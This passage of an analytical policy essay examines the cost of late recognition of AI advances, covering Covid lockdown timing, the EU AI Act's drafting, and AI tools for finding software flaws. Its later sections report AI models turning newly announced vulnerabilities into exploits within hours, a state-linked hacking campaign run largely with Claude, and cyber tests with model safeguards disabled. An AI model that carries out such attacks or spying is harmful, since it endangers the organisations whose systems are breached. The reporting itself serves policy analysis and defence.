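Late recognition closes some of these options more than others. AISI points out that once a developer has released an open-weight model, nobody can withdraw it or monitor its use, so an institution that accepts the danger a month after release can no longer limit the model's spread. The institution can still train staff and plan for recovery. The formula treats people as either exposed or protected, but a good recovery plan reduces the harm of each exposed month even if it does not shorten the exposure.

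### Harm that multiplies and benefits that add up

Suppose fraud costs £1 million in the first exposed month of the invented case. If the monthly loss stays at that level, 8 exposed months cost £8 million and 5 cost £5 million, so the three-month recognition lag costs £3 million. If the monthly loss doubles every four months, 8 months cost about £15.9 million and 5 cost about £7.3 million. The same lag then costs £8.6 million, because the extra months come at the end, when monthly losses are highest.

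Missed benefits usually add up more evenly. If a diagnostic tool would help 100 patients a month, a hospital that adopts it three months late fails to help 300. Both patterns have exceptions. A research tool can speed up the work that produces the next tool, so the lost benefit compounds. Fraud can stop growing once the easy victims run out.

For AI, the best-measured growth is in capability. AISI measures hacking capability with the same kind of measure as METR, the length of task that a model can complete 80% of the time. Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections* reports that AISI's estimate of the doubling time for this length fell from 8 months in November 2025 to 4.7 months in February 2026. Over the 14 months that the invented regulator needs, capability grows about 3.4-fold if it doubles every 8 months and about 11-fold if it doubles every 4. Since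 open models trail by 6 months in the example, attackers in month 14 have models only as capable as the frontier models of month 8. These are twice as capable as the model that the regulator first saw at the slower rate, and four times as capable at the faster one. A rule written for that model may therefore be too weak when it takes effect.

A model that can complete tasks four times as long does not necessarily do four times as much harm. In *Lessons from complexity theory for AI governance*, Kolt, Shur-Ofry and Cohen (2025) argue that when a risk spreads exponentially through connected systems, the costs of delay are often multiplicative, while the costs of early action are often linear. Delay can then cost orders of magnitude more. They support this with an earlier article, co-written by Shur-Ofry, on the legal response to Covid-19. They have no data on the cost of delay in AI and leave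 the study of particular settings to future work.

The claim that a short delay in recognising an AI advance could cost ten times as much as early action holds only where harm grows quickly and early action costs little. Tenfold growth takes about 3.3 doublings. If harm from AI grew as fast as a capability that doubles every four months, it would take about 13 months to grow tenfold, and with an eight-month doubling time it would take nearly 27. At these rates, a recognition lag of three months would multiply the monthly harm by at most 1.7. A delay that short would cost ten times as much as early action only if harm grew much faster or the early measure cost very little. Kolt and colleagues have such low-cost measures in mind when they suggest that regulators require extra safeguards after interim test results. If acting early meant banning a useful product, it could cost more than the delay.

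### One week in March 2020

Covid-19 is the best-measured case of the damage delay does when harm multiplies. On 16 March 2020 the UK government advised people to isolate if ill and to keep their distance from others, and on 23 March it imposed a mandatory lockdown. The UK Covid-19 Inquiry's *Module 2 Report 'In Brief' summary*, from November 2025, concludes that the lockdown should have come a week earlier, and cites modelling that this would have meant about 23,000 fewer deaths in England up to 1 July 2020. The British Medical Association's article *23,000 COVID deaths could have been avoided with earlier lockdown, inquiry finds* gives this as 48% of deaths in the first wave. By that estimate, the one-week delay nearly doubled the number of deaths, from roughly 25,000 to 48,000.

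The estimate comes from a model by Neil Ferguson's team at Imperial College London. In evidence to the UK Covid-19 Inquiry (2023), Ferguson estimated that the epidemic was doubling every 3.7 to 4.2 days in mid-March. A week of growth at that rate multiplies infections by 3.2 to 3.7, so stopping it a week sooner should prevent about 70% of them. The 48% is lower, probably because people had already begun to change their behaviour after the advice of 16 March. *Estimating the effects of lockdown timing on COVID-19 cases and deaths* used another model and got a result closer to 70%. It estimated that acting a week earlier would have reduced confirmed cases by 74% by 1 June and prevented about 34,000 deaths.

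Critics dispute both the number and the way the Inquiry presented it. GB News' *Covid inquiry under fire after claim 23,000 lives could have been saved* reports that Carl Heneghan and Tom Jefferson, who work at Oxford, accused the Inquiry of treating speculative modelling as settled fact. The Inquiry partly conceded this in a February letter to the Office for Statistics Regulation, in which Ben Connah (2026) accepted that the word "established" in the executive summary was too definitive. The main report says only that an earlier lockdown "could have" prevented the deaths. Connah maintained that the wider finding, that a lockdown a week earlier would have saved many thousands of lives, rests on all the evidence rather than one model.

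The date of the peak is a more serious problem for the estimate. Wood, Wit and colleagues (2025), in *Some statistical aspects of the Covid-19 response*, point out that deaths, intensive-care occupancy and ventilator use had all peaked by 10 April, while a graph that officials showed the prime minister on 24 March put the peak between 15 and 20 April. Deaths from Covid-19 typically came about three weeks after infection, so a peak in deaths by 10 April suggests that infections were falling, or close to it, when the lockdown began. If so, the voluntary measures had already achieved much of the reduction in transmission, and a lockdown on 16 March would have saved fewer lives than the Imperial model implies. It is still hard to doubt that an earlier lockdown would have saved lives, since infections were growing very fast in mid-March.

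Even if the estimate of 23,000 deaths is right, it covers the full week's delay, and disbelief probably caused only part of that delay. The Inquiry also blames poor testing, which hid how far the virus had spread, and misleading assurances from the health department. Ferguson adds that the government's scientific advisers wanted comparable estimates from several independent groups, which delayed their confirmation of important findings. His own group produced some of the estimates, so he had an interest in saying this. But if he is right, a reasonable standard of proof further delayed recognition when a few days mattered a great deal.

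The Inquiry also found that if the government had introduced restrictions sooner, the lockdown might have been shorter or unnecessary, so milder measures may have been enough. The same uncertainty about the models applies to this finding.

### From an epidemic to AI

Delay in responding to AI can also be measured in doublings. Britain's Covid epidemic went through about 1.75 doublings in one week of March 2020. An AI capability that doubles every eight months takes 14 months to grow by the same factor, and one that doubles every four months takes 7. An institution that needs more than a year to respond to AI may therefore face as much growth as the British government did in that week, though the pace feels much slower.

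Waiting for confirmation also does more harm as AI capabilities grow faster. AISI spent five months designing and building Zero Energy, a simulated company network with strong defences. In December The Jakarta Post's *OpenAI models crack 'hardest' UK cybersecurity test* (2026) reported that an OpenAI model had solved it the first time AISI used it. By AISI's February estimate, the length of task that models can complete would have doubled while the institute was building the test. Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) lists limits to this result: the network had no human defenders, AISI had switched off the models' safeguards, and a configuration error gave the models a better starting position than AISI intended. Waiting for a test without these flaws would take even longer.

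Infections grow because infected people infect others, so a lockdown that prevents one case also prevents the cases that would have followed. AI capabilities, however, grow because companies train better models. A bank that adds a security check doesn't slow that growth and prevents only the frauds that the check stops. AI capability is also less closely linked to harm than infection is. By 2025 AI had matched top virologists on a written test, yet novices in the later trial did no better at laboratory tasks with AI than without it. Defenders can also use the new models, whereas no vaccine was available in March 2020.

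Some harms from AI could still spread like an infection. Kolt and colleagues give the example of a flaw in an automated trading tool that many firms use, where one failure could set off others. Malicious code that copies itself between computers would spread in the same way. Such harm could double in days or hours, and a recognition lag of even a week would then greatly increase the damage. For fraud and break-ins that criminals commit one at a time, the number of criminals and the hours they can work limit the growth, so it is better to estimate at first that damage adds up month by month. AI agents that work unattended weaken that limit, because one criminal can then run many attacks at once.

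## From GPT-3 to the laws and school rules that followed ChatGPT

The European Union's AI Act is a useful real case of these lags because its drafts are dated. OpenAI published its GPT-3 paper in May 2020. In April 2021 the European Commission, the EU's executive, proposed the Act without any rules for models of that kind. ChatGPT came out on 30 November 2022. The EU's institutions agreed on rules for general-purpose AI models in December 2023, and companies had to follow them from August 2025. The Commission could enforce them from 2 August 2026, a little over six years after the GPT-3 paper.

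The drafts partly support the common account that ChatGPT caught lawmakers unprepared. They also show that outside experts had pointed to the gap 15 months before ChatGPT, and that when the member states' governments first addressed the gap in a draft, they wrote it into the law.

### What GPT-3 showed in 2020

OpenAI trained GPT-3 to predict the next word in a text. A user could then show it a few examples of a task, such as faulty English sentences with their corrections, and it would often do the task on new cases without further training. GPT-3 was over a hundred times larger than GPT-2 and much better at learning from examples in this way.

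*Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (2020) described GPT-3's faults. Over long passages, the model sometimes repeated itself, contradicted itself and lost the thread. It struggled with questions such as whether cheese melts in a fridge, and did little better than guess when tested on whether one sentence implies another. It was also expensive and inconvenient to run. Even its successes needed checking. When it corrected a sentence about renting a house cheap, it dropped the word "cheap". The paper still warned that better machine-written text would help people with harmful aims as well as useful ones.

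In October 2020, researchers from OpenAI, Stanford and other universities met to discuss GPT-3. *Understanding the Capabilities, Limitations, and Societal Impact of Large Language Models* (Tamkin, Brundage and colleagues, 2021) reports that several participants thought a leading developer might have only six to nine months before others could reproduce its results, which was in effect an estimate of the adaptation buffer. They wanted the leaders to use that time to set norms for the field. One participant suggested a law requiring people to disclose when AI had written a text. Participants also expected language models to affect education by changing how people write and assess essays.

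One participant observed that nobody could list in advance everything a model might do if it accepts any text as input, which later mattered a great deal for the law. Stanford's Center for Research on Foundation Models discussed the same feature at length in *On the Opportunities and Risks of Foundation Models* (August 2021). *General-purpose AI regulation and the European Union AI Act* (Gstrein, Haleem and Zwitter, 2024) explains that developers once needed a new model and new data for each task but could now adapt one very large model to many tasks.

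### A law about uses

The Commission had been preparing its proposal since 2018. According to a New York Times article that the Deccan Herald republished in late 2023, European policymakers decided in 2020 to regulate how people use AI rather than the technology itself, which they considered neither good nor bad. *Demystifying the Draft EU Artificial Intelligence Act* (2021) explains that they adapted their method from EU product safety law, so the maker of a risky system would have to show that the system met certain requirements before selling it. Software that screens job applicants would be subject to strict duties, unlike spam filters. The rules for chatbots would be light, mainly requiring disclosure that they are machines.

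A model with no single purpose is hard to place in such a scheme. If a company adapted GPT-3 to help make decisions about patients, the use would be risky, but the proposal did not make clear whether OpenAI or the company would have to meet the requirements. Clarke, Whittlestone and colleagues raised this problem on 10 August 2021 in *Submission of Feedback to the European Commission's Proposal for a Regulation*, their reply to the Commission's public consultation. They supported the proposal in general, but strongly advised the Commission to work out how to regulate high-risk uses of systems such as GPT-3 before these became more dominant in the market. They also noticed that the Commission could add new high-risk uses only within eight areas, and that a digital assistant giving people medical, legal or financial advice did not appear to fall within any of them.

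The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on the risks of advanced AI, had published its own response, the *FLI Position Paper on the EU AI Act* (2021), six days earlier. According to a literature note, the paper used GPT-3 as an example of bias because the model often linked Muslims with violence in the sentences it wrote.

Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley who advised the Commission, told The New York Times that he had returned a draft with 20 pages of comments. He objected that the list of high-risk uses excluded "ChatGPT and most AI systems". He said this after ChatGPT came out, so the two dated submissions are better evidence of what officials could have known in 2021.

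### Leaving general-purpose AI out, then bringing it in

A Commission proposal becomes law only when the European Parliament and the Council of the EU, where the member states' governments sit, agree on a text. The governments take turns chairing the Council for six months each. Slovenia chaired it in the second half of 2021, and the Council of the EU's *Progress report* (2021), from 22 November, announced a new section on general-purpose AI. Slovenia was concerned that a developer may have little influence over whether the products others build from its system follow the rules, so the new article placed the duties on whoever gave the system a particular purpose.

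Open Future's *Slovenian presidency proposal to exclude GPAI from scope* (2021) quotes the proposal's explanation that selling a general-purpose system "should not, as such, trigger any of the requirements" of the AI Act. Brussels Privacy Hub's *How the EU Council is rewriting the AI Act* also interprets the text as excluding all general-purpose systems. Under the proposal, a company that adapted GPT-3 for a hospital would have had to meet all the requirements and OpenAI none, even though only OpenAI knew how it had trained the model.

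France, which chaired the Council next, reversed this. The Council of the EU's *Text de compromis de la présidence* (2022), dated 13 May, deleted the Slovenian article. Any general-purpose system that people might use for a high-risk purpose would have to meet requirements on risk management, data, documentation, accuracy and security, whether or not the customer trained it further. Its developer would have to keep the technical documents for ten years and give companies building on the system the information they needed.

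The exceptions were wide, covering small and medium-sized companies and any developer that ruled out high-risk uses in its instructions, provided it did so in good faith and had no sufficient reason to expect misuse. In a later brief with more than 50 signatories, the AI Now Institute argued that a standard legal disclaimer should not let a large company hand all its responsibility to smaller ones.

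The French text predates ChatGPT by six and a half months, so some officials had clearly accepted that general-purpose AI needed rules. It is less clear that they had noticed AI becoming more capable. Their definition begins with image and speech recognition, which computers had done for years, and Hacker, Engel and Mauer (2023), in *Regulating ChatGPT and other Large Generative AI Models*, point out that it would cover every simple image recogniser. The text settles who is responsible when several companies contribute to one product, but does not mention that a few models had become far more able than the rest. Hacker and colleagues add that the amendment caused little debate at first.

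The Council adopted its position on 6 December 2022, six days after ChatGPT appeared and too soon for the chatbot to have influenced it much. Under that position, some of the high-risk requirements would apply to general-purpose AI, but only after a public consultation, an assessment of the likely effects, and a further legal act specifying how they would apply (Council of the EU, 2022). This would have left time to fit the rules to the technology, but it also delayed the decision about what developers had to do.

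### The year after ChatGPT

By January 2023 ChatGPT had an estimated 100 million monthly users. In February two members of the European Parliament proposed to classify foundation models, the large models that developers adapt to many tasks, as high-risk. Hacker described to Tech Monitor "this kind of race to regulate something that the legislators weren't really ready for". Under the proposal, the strict duties for high-risk systems would apply even to a model that helps write a message for a child's birthday card. Developers would also have to foresee and manage every possible risky use of their models. Hacker and his co-writers wanted most duties to fall on the people and companies that use a model for a particular purpose.

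The European Parliament settled on separate rules for foundation models. K&L Gates' *European Parliament Adopts Negotiating Mandate on European Union's Artificial Intelligence Act* (2023) gives the vote on 14 June as 499 to 28, with 93 abstentions. Developers would have to identify and reduce risks before release and register their models in an EU database, according to Berkman Klein Center's *The EU AI Act*. Makers of generative models would also have to publish a summary of the copyrighted material they trained on. More than 150 executives from companies such as Siemens and Airbus wrote to the EU authorities, saying the law could damage Europe's competitiveness.

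By October the governments of France, Germany and Italy opposed strict rules for general-purpose models because they feared the rules would hurt their own start-ups. France had brought these models into the law 17 months earlier. Nobody in this dispute doubted that the models were powerful, so the time the dispute took counts as part of the decision lag.

Negotiators settled much of the final text at the end. For the fourth round of talks between Parliament, the Council of the EU and the Commission, the Council had a description of possible compromises on foundation models but no draft wording. In a later note, the Council said the new rules would need a central enforcement body, the AI Office, because national authorities would supervise other AI systems. The fourth version of the *Compromise proposal on general purpose AI models/general purpose AI systems* (2023), from 6 December, still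 had parts of the exemption for open-source models in square brackets, which usually mark unsettled wording. Negotiators reached a deal two days later, after 36 hours of talks.

Under the deal, every developer of a general-purpose model must document it, inform the companies that build on it, adopt a policy for complying with copyright law and publish a summary of its training content. Developers of open-source models have only the last two duties. Models capable enough to cause serious harm across the EU are classed as having "systemic risk", and their developers must also test them for dangerous behaviour, report serious incidents and protect the models against cyberattack.

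### What the late drafting cost

Gstrein and colleagues find the rules for systemic risk too vague in one place and too exact in another. The law refers loosely to "high-impact capabilities", then presumes that a model has them if its training took more than 10<sup>25</sup> arithmetic operations. It seems to them that the legislators stopped considering the technical details and wrote down enough for officials to start investigating the largest models. The threshold also doesn't count gains from computing power used after training. However, the Commission can designate a model below the threshold as a systemic risk, so officials can make up for this if they notice the model in time.

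More time might not have produced a better threshold. Wang, Selbst and colleagues (2026) argue in *Distinguishing Task-Specific and General-Purpose AI in Regulation* that when a model has thousands of uses, regulators can measure little except technical properties such as size and computing power, which are poor guides to harm. They think any rule for models themselves, rather than their uses, will be broad and shallow.

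The negotiators left the details of the duties to a voluntary code of practice, which companies can follow to show that they comply. Risto Uuk, in *ChatGPT Didn't Break the AI Act. It Showed Why Adaptive Regulation Matters* (2026), presents this as good design, because officials can update a code without reopening the law. The code came out on 10 July 2025, 23 days before the duties began. Nearly a thousand participants had worked on it, so its content did not surprise the large developers, but a smaller company that had waited for the final version had only those 23 days to prepare.

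For the first year the Commission could not punish anyone who broke the rules. Since 2 August 2026 it can demand information, order a model off the market and fine its developer up to 3% of worldwide turnover. Models already on sale before August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply. The delay before enforcement gave the AI Office time to recruit. In 2024 Gstrein and colleagues reported doubts that it could find enough experts. According to Uuk, the office had more than 125 staff by July 2026 and planned to have over 140.

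Some parts of the AI Act needed fixing before they were fully in force. In the Council of the EU's *Revised mandate for negotiations* (2026), the country chairing the Council asked the other governments for room to negotiate several amendments. Two of these concerned how the AI Office and national authorities divide the work when the same company makes both a model and the product built on it, and how long companies have to add machine-readable marks to the output of generative systems already in use. Both questions arose because the Act now covered general-purpose and generative AI. Another amendment concerned a deadline for national testing schemes, which has little to do with ChatGPT, so the late drafting does not explain every change.

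The late drafting does not seem to have delayed the law. Most of the Act was due to apply from August 2026, a year after the general-purpose rules. A faster legislature might have done worse, because an Act completed in late 2021 from the Slovenian text would have exempted GPT-3 and similar models. The Berkman Klein Center calls it fortunate that ChatGPT arrived while Parliament was still deliberating, and asks how often lawmakers can count on such luck.

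### Surprise or adaptation

The New York Times reported that ChatGPT "blindsided" European policymakers, and Gstrein and colleagues write that its popularity surprised them. Uuk disagrees. He writes that the Future of Life Institute and others reported the gap in the EU's draft law in August 2021, and that two Council presidencies worked on it before ChatGPT made it "politically impossible to ignore". The EU then changed the draft during negotiations and created an office able to keep the rules up to date.

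Uuk works for the Future of Life Institute and helped to shape these provisions, so he has a reason to think well of them. He is also generous to the Slovenian draft. He says it raised the idea that general-purpose AI might need its own treatment, which is true, but the treatment it proposed was an exemption. His dates are otherwise sound, and the newspaper's own reporting supports part of his case. It reported that the Council had just agreed to regulate general-purpose AI when ChatGPT arrived, and that Dragos Tudorache, one of Parliament's lead negotiators, had already argued that the law must cover it.

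Tudorache still told the newspaper that ChatGPT had revealed a "blind spot". The two accounts can both be true if officials understood the legal gap but not how capable the models were becoming or how many people would use one directly. The Council's drafts also suggest this, because they deal with companies that build products from general-purpose AI, whereas tens of millions of people soon used ChatGPT in a browser for whatever they liked.

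### Was the European Union late?

The gain was real, so the answer to the first of the four tests is yes. Whether the evidence was available is harder to answer, because GPT-3 was much less useful than ChatGPT. A model that only continues a text does not reliably do what its user wants. OpenAI's *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (March 2022) describes next-word prediction as "only a proxy" for what people want from a model, and reports promising results from training models to follow instructions. In 2020, a sceptical official could fairly have called GPT-3 an interesting research result with obvious faults. A very careful reader might have expected improvement, since the GPT-3 paper suggested training models on human preferences, but could not have known how soon it would come.

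The table gives the months from each event that could count as sound evidence to three of the EU's steps.

| Evidence | French text (May 2022) | Council position (December 2022) | Final deal (December 2023) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 paper (May 2020) | 24 | 31 | 43 |
| Consultation replies (August 2021) | 9 | 16 | 28 |
| Instruction-following paper (March 2022) | 2 | 9 | 21 |
| ChatGPT (November 2022) | 6 months before | 6 days | 12 |

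For the legal gap, the fairest starting point is August 2021, when Clarke and colleagues argued in their submission that a law that sorts AI by purpose cannot classify a system without one. That holds even if GPT-3 was mediocre, as long as companies built products on it. The French text followed nine months later, which is quick for a legislature. The case for stricter duties on the most capable models depends on what those models can do, so 2022 is a more reasonable starting point for those duties.

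The third test is whether an available action would have helped. The Commission could have put general-purpose AI into its proposal or accepted the advice of August 2021. Either would have given negotiators two more years to work on the text. The rules probably would not have come into force much sooner, because they were part of a larger law and negotiators also had to settle how police may use AI. Gstrein and colleagues report that this question was even more controversial.

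People also disagree about whether rules for models prevent much harm. Wang and colleagues, like Hacker and his co-writers, think that regulators should look mainly at how models are used, which is close to the Commission's original approach. The AI Now Institute replies that companies further down the supply chain lack the access and resources to correct faults that a developer built in. The Future of Life Institute's *General Purpose AI and the AI Act* (2022), also from before ChatGPT, cites a warning by the Dutch organisation ALLAI that exempting general-purpose AI could stifle innovation.

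The answer depends partly on who causes the harm. If a hospital buys a biased tool, a regulator can make the hospital or its supplier test it. If a fraudster uses a model to write false emails, the regulator has no law-abiding company to regulate at the point of use, and the developer is one of the few parties that can act. Wang and colleagues would reply that other rules already apply to fraud and a regulator can strengthen the defences around each kind of crime. But a developer that monitors its own model can stop some misuse that nobody else would see.

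On the fourth test, disbelief explains only part of the delay. About 74 months passed between the GPT-3 paper and the start of enforcement, and 44 of them came after ChatGPT, when no one seriously doubted the technology. Disbelief can therefore explain at most 30 months, even if GPT-3 was sound evidence from the day the paper came out. The real figure is probably much lower, since the Slovenian draft was based on concern about who should bear responsibility. Even with instant recognition, a law this broad would have taken years to agree and apply.

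### The United States

Some parts of the US government had reacted early. In March 2021 the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence, which Congress had created, warned that the country was not ready to compete in AI or defend itself against it. In October 2022, weeks before ChatGPT, the Commerce Department restricted exports to China of advanced AI chips and the equipment for making them. Its officials had evidently accepted that computing power would matter for military strength. But export controls did not prepare schools, employers or consumers, and Congress as a whole paid little attention to AI.

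Jack Clark, a founder of Anthropic, had given tutorials on AI in Washington for years. He told The New York Times that usually only a few congressional aides came, but that after ChatGPT, lawmakers and their staff packed the room. Clark benefits from seeming worth hearing, but his account is plausible, and it suggests that attention changed more than the evidence did. Few of those lawmakers could have judged a technical paper in 2021, so many had probably not heard the case for GPT-3.

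The neglect left Congress dependent on the companies it meant to regulate. In May 2023, Congressman Ted Lieu hosted a dinner for more than 50 lawmakers with Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive. "We're not experts," Lieu said. Altman met more than 100 members of Congress in the first half of that year. The White House asked four leading companies to write their own safety commitments, asked Microsoft to add promises to its draft, and announced the final commitments in July. These included testing by outsiders, which most of the companies were already doing.

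President Biden signed an executive order on AI in October 2023, eleven months after ChatGPT's release. It could take effect almost at once because a president can instruct federal agencies without a vote in Congress. For the same reason it was easy to undo, and President Trump revoked it in January 2025. The EU reached its deal on the AI Act about a month after Biden's order, but the European rules took effect much more slowly, and amending them requires the agreement of both Parliament and Council.

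Some experts thought the slow American response was sensible. Alex Engler of the Brookings Institution told Tech Monitor in 2023 that he usually saw policymakers' lack of a special plan for generative AI as "a sign of responsible policy making". He thought governments could adapt existing ideas about discrimination, cybersecurity and online platforms to most of the harms people had identified. But he criticised the Biden administration for not enforcing a 2019 executive order that required federal departments to plan for AI. In that case, officials had recognised the need to plan years earlier but had not done the work.

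### Schools

Schools could act much faster than legislatures. In January 2023, about five weeks after ChatGPT appeared, New York City's public school system, the largest in the United States, blocked it on school devices and networks. The city lifted the ban in May. The ban is poor evidence that the school system doubted ChatGPT's abilities, because a school system that bans a tool within weeks has accepted that it works. The ban had limited effect, since pupils could still use ChatGPT on their own phones and at home, but pupils who had neither a phone nor home access could no longer use it.

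If schools reacted too late, the delay began before ChatGPT. GPT-3 could already write essays in 2020, and Tamkin and colleagues reported what their workshop expected for essays and assessment in February 2021, 21 months before ChatGPT's release. But their report gave education only one sentence, and a head teacher had no reason to read it. OpenAI also controlled who could use GPT-3, and the model still lost coherence over long passages, which is a serious fault in an essay. It is more reasonable to criticise an education ministry with someone assigned to follow AI research than to criticise a school.

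Such a ministry could have told schools to have pupils write more of their assessed work in class and explain it aloud, and could have begun training teachers. It could have done this without forecasting when a better model would arrive. The changes would have taken up teachers' time and left pupils with less practice at long essays, which take more hours than a lesson allows. A ministry that doubted GPT-3 could have tried the changes in a few schools first.

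The loss from not preparing is hard to estimate because ChatGPT can help or harm learning. A pupil who hands in an essay written by the chatbot misses the practice, while one who asks it to explain a mistake may learn something the teacher had no time to teach. Higher homework marks don't distinguish them, since both hand in better work. A study would have to test pupils without the chatbot and compare schools that changed their teaching early with similar schools that did not. Even a large difference could be attributed to late recognition only if the slower schools had doubted the technology.

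## Cyber defence and AI that finds software flaws

Unlike a school that adapts late to ChatGPT, a security team has opponents. People who break into computer systems can use the same AI tools, and they gain whenever they take up a tool first. Programmers still had good reasons to doubt AI. Until August 2025, the team behind curl, one of the world's most widely installed programs, had received plenty of false reports of security flaws that appeared to have been found with AI, but no correct ones.

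### The race between a flaw and its patch

A vulnerability is a mistake in a program that lets an outsider do something its makers did not intend, such as read another customer's records. A patch is a change that corrects the mistake, and an exploit is a working method of using it. Someone who finds a vulnerability and wants it fixed normally tells the program's maintainers privately. The maintainers check the report, write a patch and publish it, usually with an entry in a public catalogue called Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures (CVE). Everyone who runs the program then has to install the patch.

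Attackers can exploit a software flaw before its maintainers know about it, or after they announce a patch but before every organisation has installed it. AI can speed up both kinds of attack. Axios' *Anthropic's Mythos can exploit new flaws in hours* (2026) reports research by Anthropic in which its model Claude Mythos Preview turned newly announced flaws into working exploits in hours, a job that used to take weeks.

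Suppose that attackers used to need 21 days to build an exploit for a newly patched flaw. An organisation that installed patches within 7 days was safe, and one that took 43 days was exposed for 22. If attackers needed only a few hours, the two organisations would be exposed for about 7 and 43 days. Prompt patching would no longer keep attackers out completely, but the faster organisation would be exposed for only about a sixth as long as the slower one.

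The same tools help defenders find flaws, and nobody can exploit a flaw once every user has patched it. According to *Claude Mythos Preview Raises Security Worries*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI, defenders will therefore have the advantage in the long term. Until then, AI may find flaws faster than people can fix them.

### The signs before 2026

In November 2024 Google announced that Big Sleep, an AI agent built by two of its research teams, had found a flaw in the widely used database program SQLite before the faulty code reached an official release. The result was real, but it was a single flaw reported by the company that built the tool, so a cautious programmer could reasonably have waited for more evidence.

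DARPA, the US military's research agency, ran an outside test in August 2025, the final of its AI Cyber Challenge. The organisers planted flaws in well-known open-source programs, and each team's AI system had to find and patch them with no human help. Teams could also try to break each other's patches, and they lost points if their own patches failed. DARPA reported that the systems found most of the planted flaws and some real ones.

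One of the programs was curl, which transfers data over networks. Its lead developer, Daniel Stenberg, thought the flaws planted in his code were rather easy to find. For instance, the organisers had added support for protocols that do not exist and put crude mistakes in that new code. He suspected the teams' harder job was sorting the planted flaws from everything else their tools reported, since one commercial tool had recently listed more than 600 possible problems in curl.

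In November 2025 Anthropic reported that a group it linked to the Chinese state had used its Claude model for most of the work in a spying campaign against about thirty organisations, and had broken into a few. Anthropic acknowledged that the model had sometimes invented results. Some security researchers doubted the account because it contained too little technical detail for anyone else to check.

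By then the UK's AISI was also estimating that models' hacking ability was doubling every eight months. The estimate gave security managers reason to expect stronger attacks, but did not identify which programs to fix.

The DARPA final is the most defensible starting point for measuring the recognition lag, because an independent body set the test and knew the right answers. But the test used planted flaws, which are easier to find than those that have survived years of expert review. Anthropic announced Mythos Preview eight months after the final, so a security team that waited for that announcement lost at most eight months.

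### Why curl's maintainers doubted AI, and what changed their minds

Perhaps thirty billion copies of curl are in use, in phones, cars, televisions and game consoles. In 2019 the project began paying people who reported genuine vulnerabilities, and by mid-2025 it had paid more than $90,000 for 81 of them. The money also attracted people who asked a chatbot for flaws and sent in whatever it produced. In a May 2025 post quoted on Simon Willison's blog, Daniel Stenberg, curl's lead developer, wrote that the project had still not seen "a single valid security report done with AI help". He announced that curl would ban anyone who sent what he called AI slop.

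By early July 2025 the curl project was receiving about two reports a week. About 20% were AI slop, and only about 5% described a genuine vulnerability. According to Stenberg, each report occupied three or four people for half an hour to three hours. Even at half an hour per person, the team spent 30 to 40 hours on reports for each genuine vulnerability. Some of its seven members had only about three hours a week for curl.

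The project tried several remedies. LWN, a news site that covers Linux, reports that Stenberg required people to declare whether they had used AI, but after three or four reports they stopped admitting it. People he banned could open new accounts. Public shaming worked a little better. The project stopped paying for reports at the end of January 2026.

By then Stenberg knew that AI could find real flaws. On 11 August 2025 the Big Sleep team had reported a genuine vulnerability in curl. In September the researcher Joshua Rogers sent the curl project more than 200 possible problems, found mostly with an AI tool called ZeroPath. The curl team made about 50 corrections from that list, dismissed some entries as false and judged many others too minor to fix. A few days later a researcher at Aisle, a company with its own AI tool, reported another genuine vulnerability.

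These results surprised Stenberg because the project already ran the strictest compiler checks and several standard analysis tools on its code, and fixed everything they found. A standard tool usually has to build the program first, and curl can be built in many combinations of options and operating systems. The AI tools read the source code directly, so they covered parts that hardly any tool had examined. They could also detect comments that did not match what the code did. Stenberg called them an excellent assistant and "more evolution than revolution".

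The team took about six weeks to accept the tools after the first correct report. It is hard to call that late, since every earlier report they had recognised as AI-assisted had been wrong. AI's reputation suffered because careless people were using it at the same time as careful ones. Rogers understood the code well enough to pick out plausible findings, while many people hoping for a reward did not check their findings at all. A project that banned all AI-assisted reports in the summer of 2025 would have avoided many false alarms, but it would also have turned away Big Sleep's reports.

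The poor reports almost disappeared in spring 2026. By 22 April the share of curl's reports that described genuine vulnerabilities had recovered to 15 or 16%, at least as high as before the slop began. On the same assumption of half an hour per person, the team now spent 10 to 13 hours checking reports for each genuine flaw. But by late May the project was receiving more than one report a day, and the team had to patch and publicly explain each genuine flaw as well as check it. Stenberg was working longer hours than ever, and his wife was worried about him.

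Ending the rewards may have improved the reports by driving away people who were only after money, but better models are the likelier cause. In a poll that Stenberg admitted was unscientific, maintainers of the Linux kernel, Firefox, Python and many other open-source projects described the same change. Curl's decision about rewards cannot explain the change in reports to the Linux kernel.

In July 2026 curl's maintainers stopped accepting vulnerability reports for a month so they could rest, and several other projects did the same. Afterwards Stenberg said the pause was possibly the project's best decision in a long while. He did not yet know whether attackers had gained from it, but said he would be surprised if they had.

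### Claude Mythos Preview

On 7 April 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview and said it would not release the model to the public. *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview's cybersecurity capabilities* (Carlini, Cheng et al., 2026) described it as a general-purpose model that was "strikingly capable at computer security tasks". In a few weeks, according to Anthropic, its staff had used the model to find thousands of vulnerabilities unknown to the software's developers. Many were critical, and every major operating system and web browser had some.

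Under Project Glasswing, Anthropic gave selected companies and open-source projects early access so that they could fix their software before similar models became common. This was a deliberate attempt to use the adaptation buffer, but access did not reach everyone quickly. In *Mythos finds a curl vulnerability*, Stenberg (2026) describes accepting an offer of access and signing a contract, then hearing nothing for weeks. Someone else eventually ran the model on curl for him, and he received the results on 6 May.

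Outsiders could not check most of Anthropic's claim in April because maintainers had patched only about 1% of the flaws, and describing the others would have helped attackers. *Claude Mythos Preview Raises Security Worries* notes that Anthropic did not say how many of the flaws had been validated. The article says caution may have been justified but that the restricted release had "elements of a publicity stunt". While its model was ahead, Anthropic had little to lose by waiting and could gain attention for a product it would later sell.

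Independent testers did find an advance. AISI called Claude Mythos Preview a step up in a field where performance was already improving rapidly, in an evaluation that OODA Loop reproduces as *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities*. Anthropic also cited the security company XBOW, which found the model a "significant step up over all existing models" on a test of attacks on websites. While testing Mythos Preview, Mozilla found and fixed 271 vulnerabilities in Firefox 150, more than ten times as many as it had found in Firefox 148 with Anthropic's earlier model Opus 4.6.

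The results for curl were much less impressive. The report on its 178,000 lines of code listed five "confirmed" vulnerabilities. Curl's security team spent several hours on them and accepted one, of low severity. Three others were behaviour already described in curl's documentation, and one was an ordinary bug. The report also described about twenty bugs that were not security problems, with barely any false alarms. Stenberg concluded that the hype about the model had been "primarily marketing". He saw no sign that it found more, or more advanced, problems than the AI tools he already used, though he thought all modern AI tools were much better at finding flaws than the older kind.

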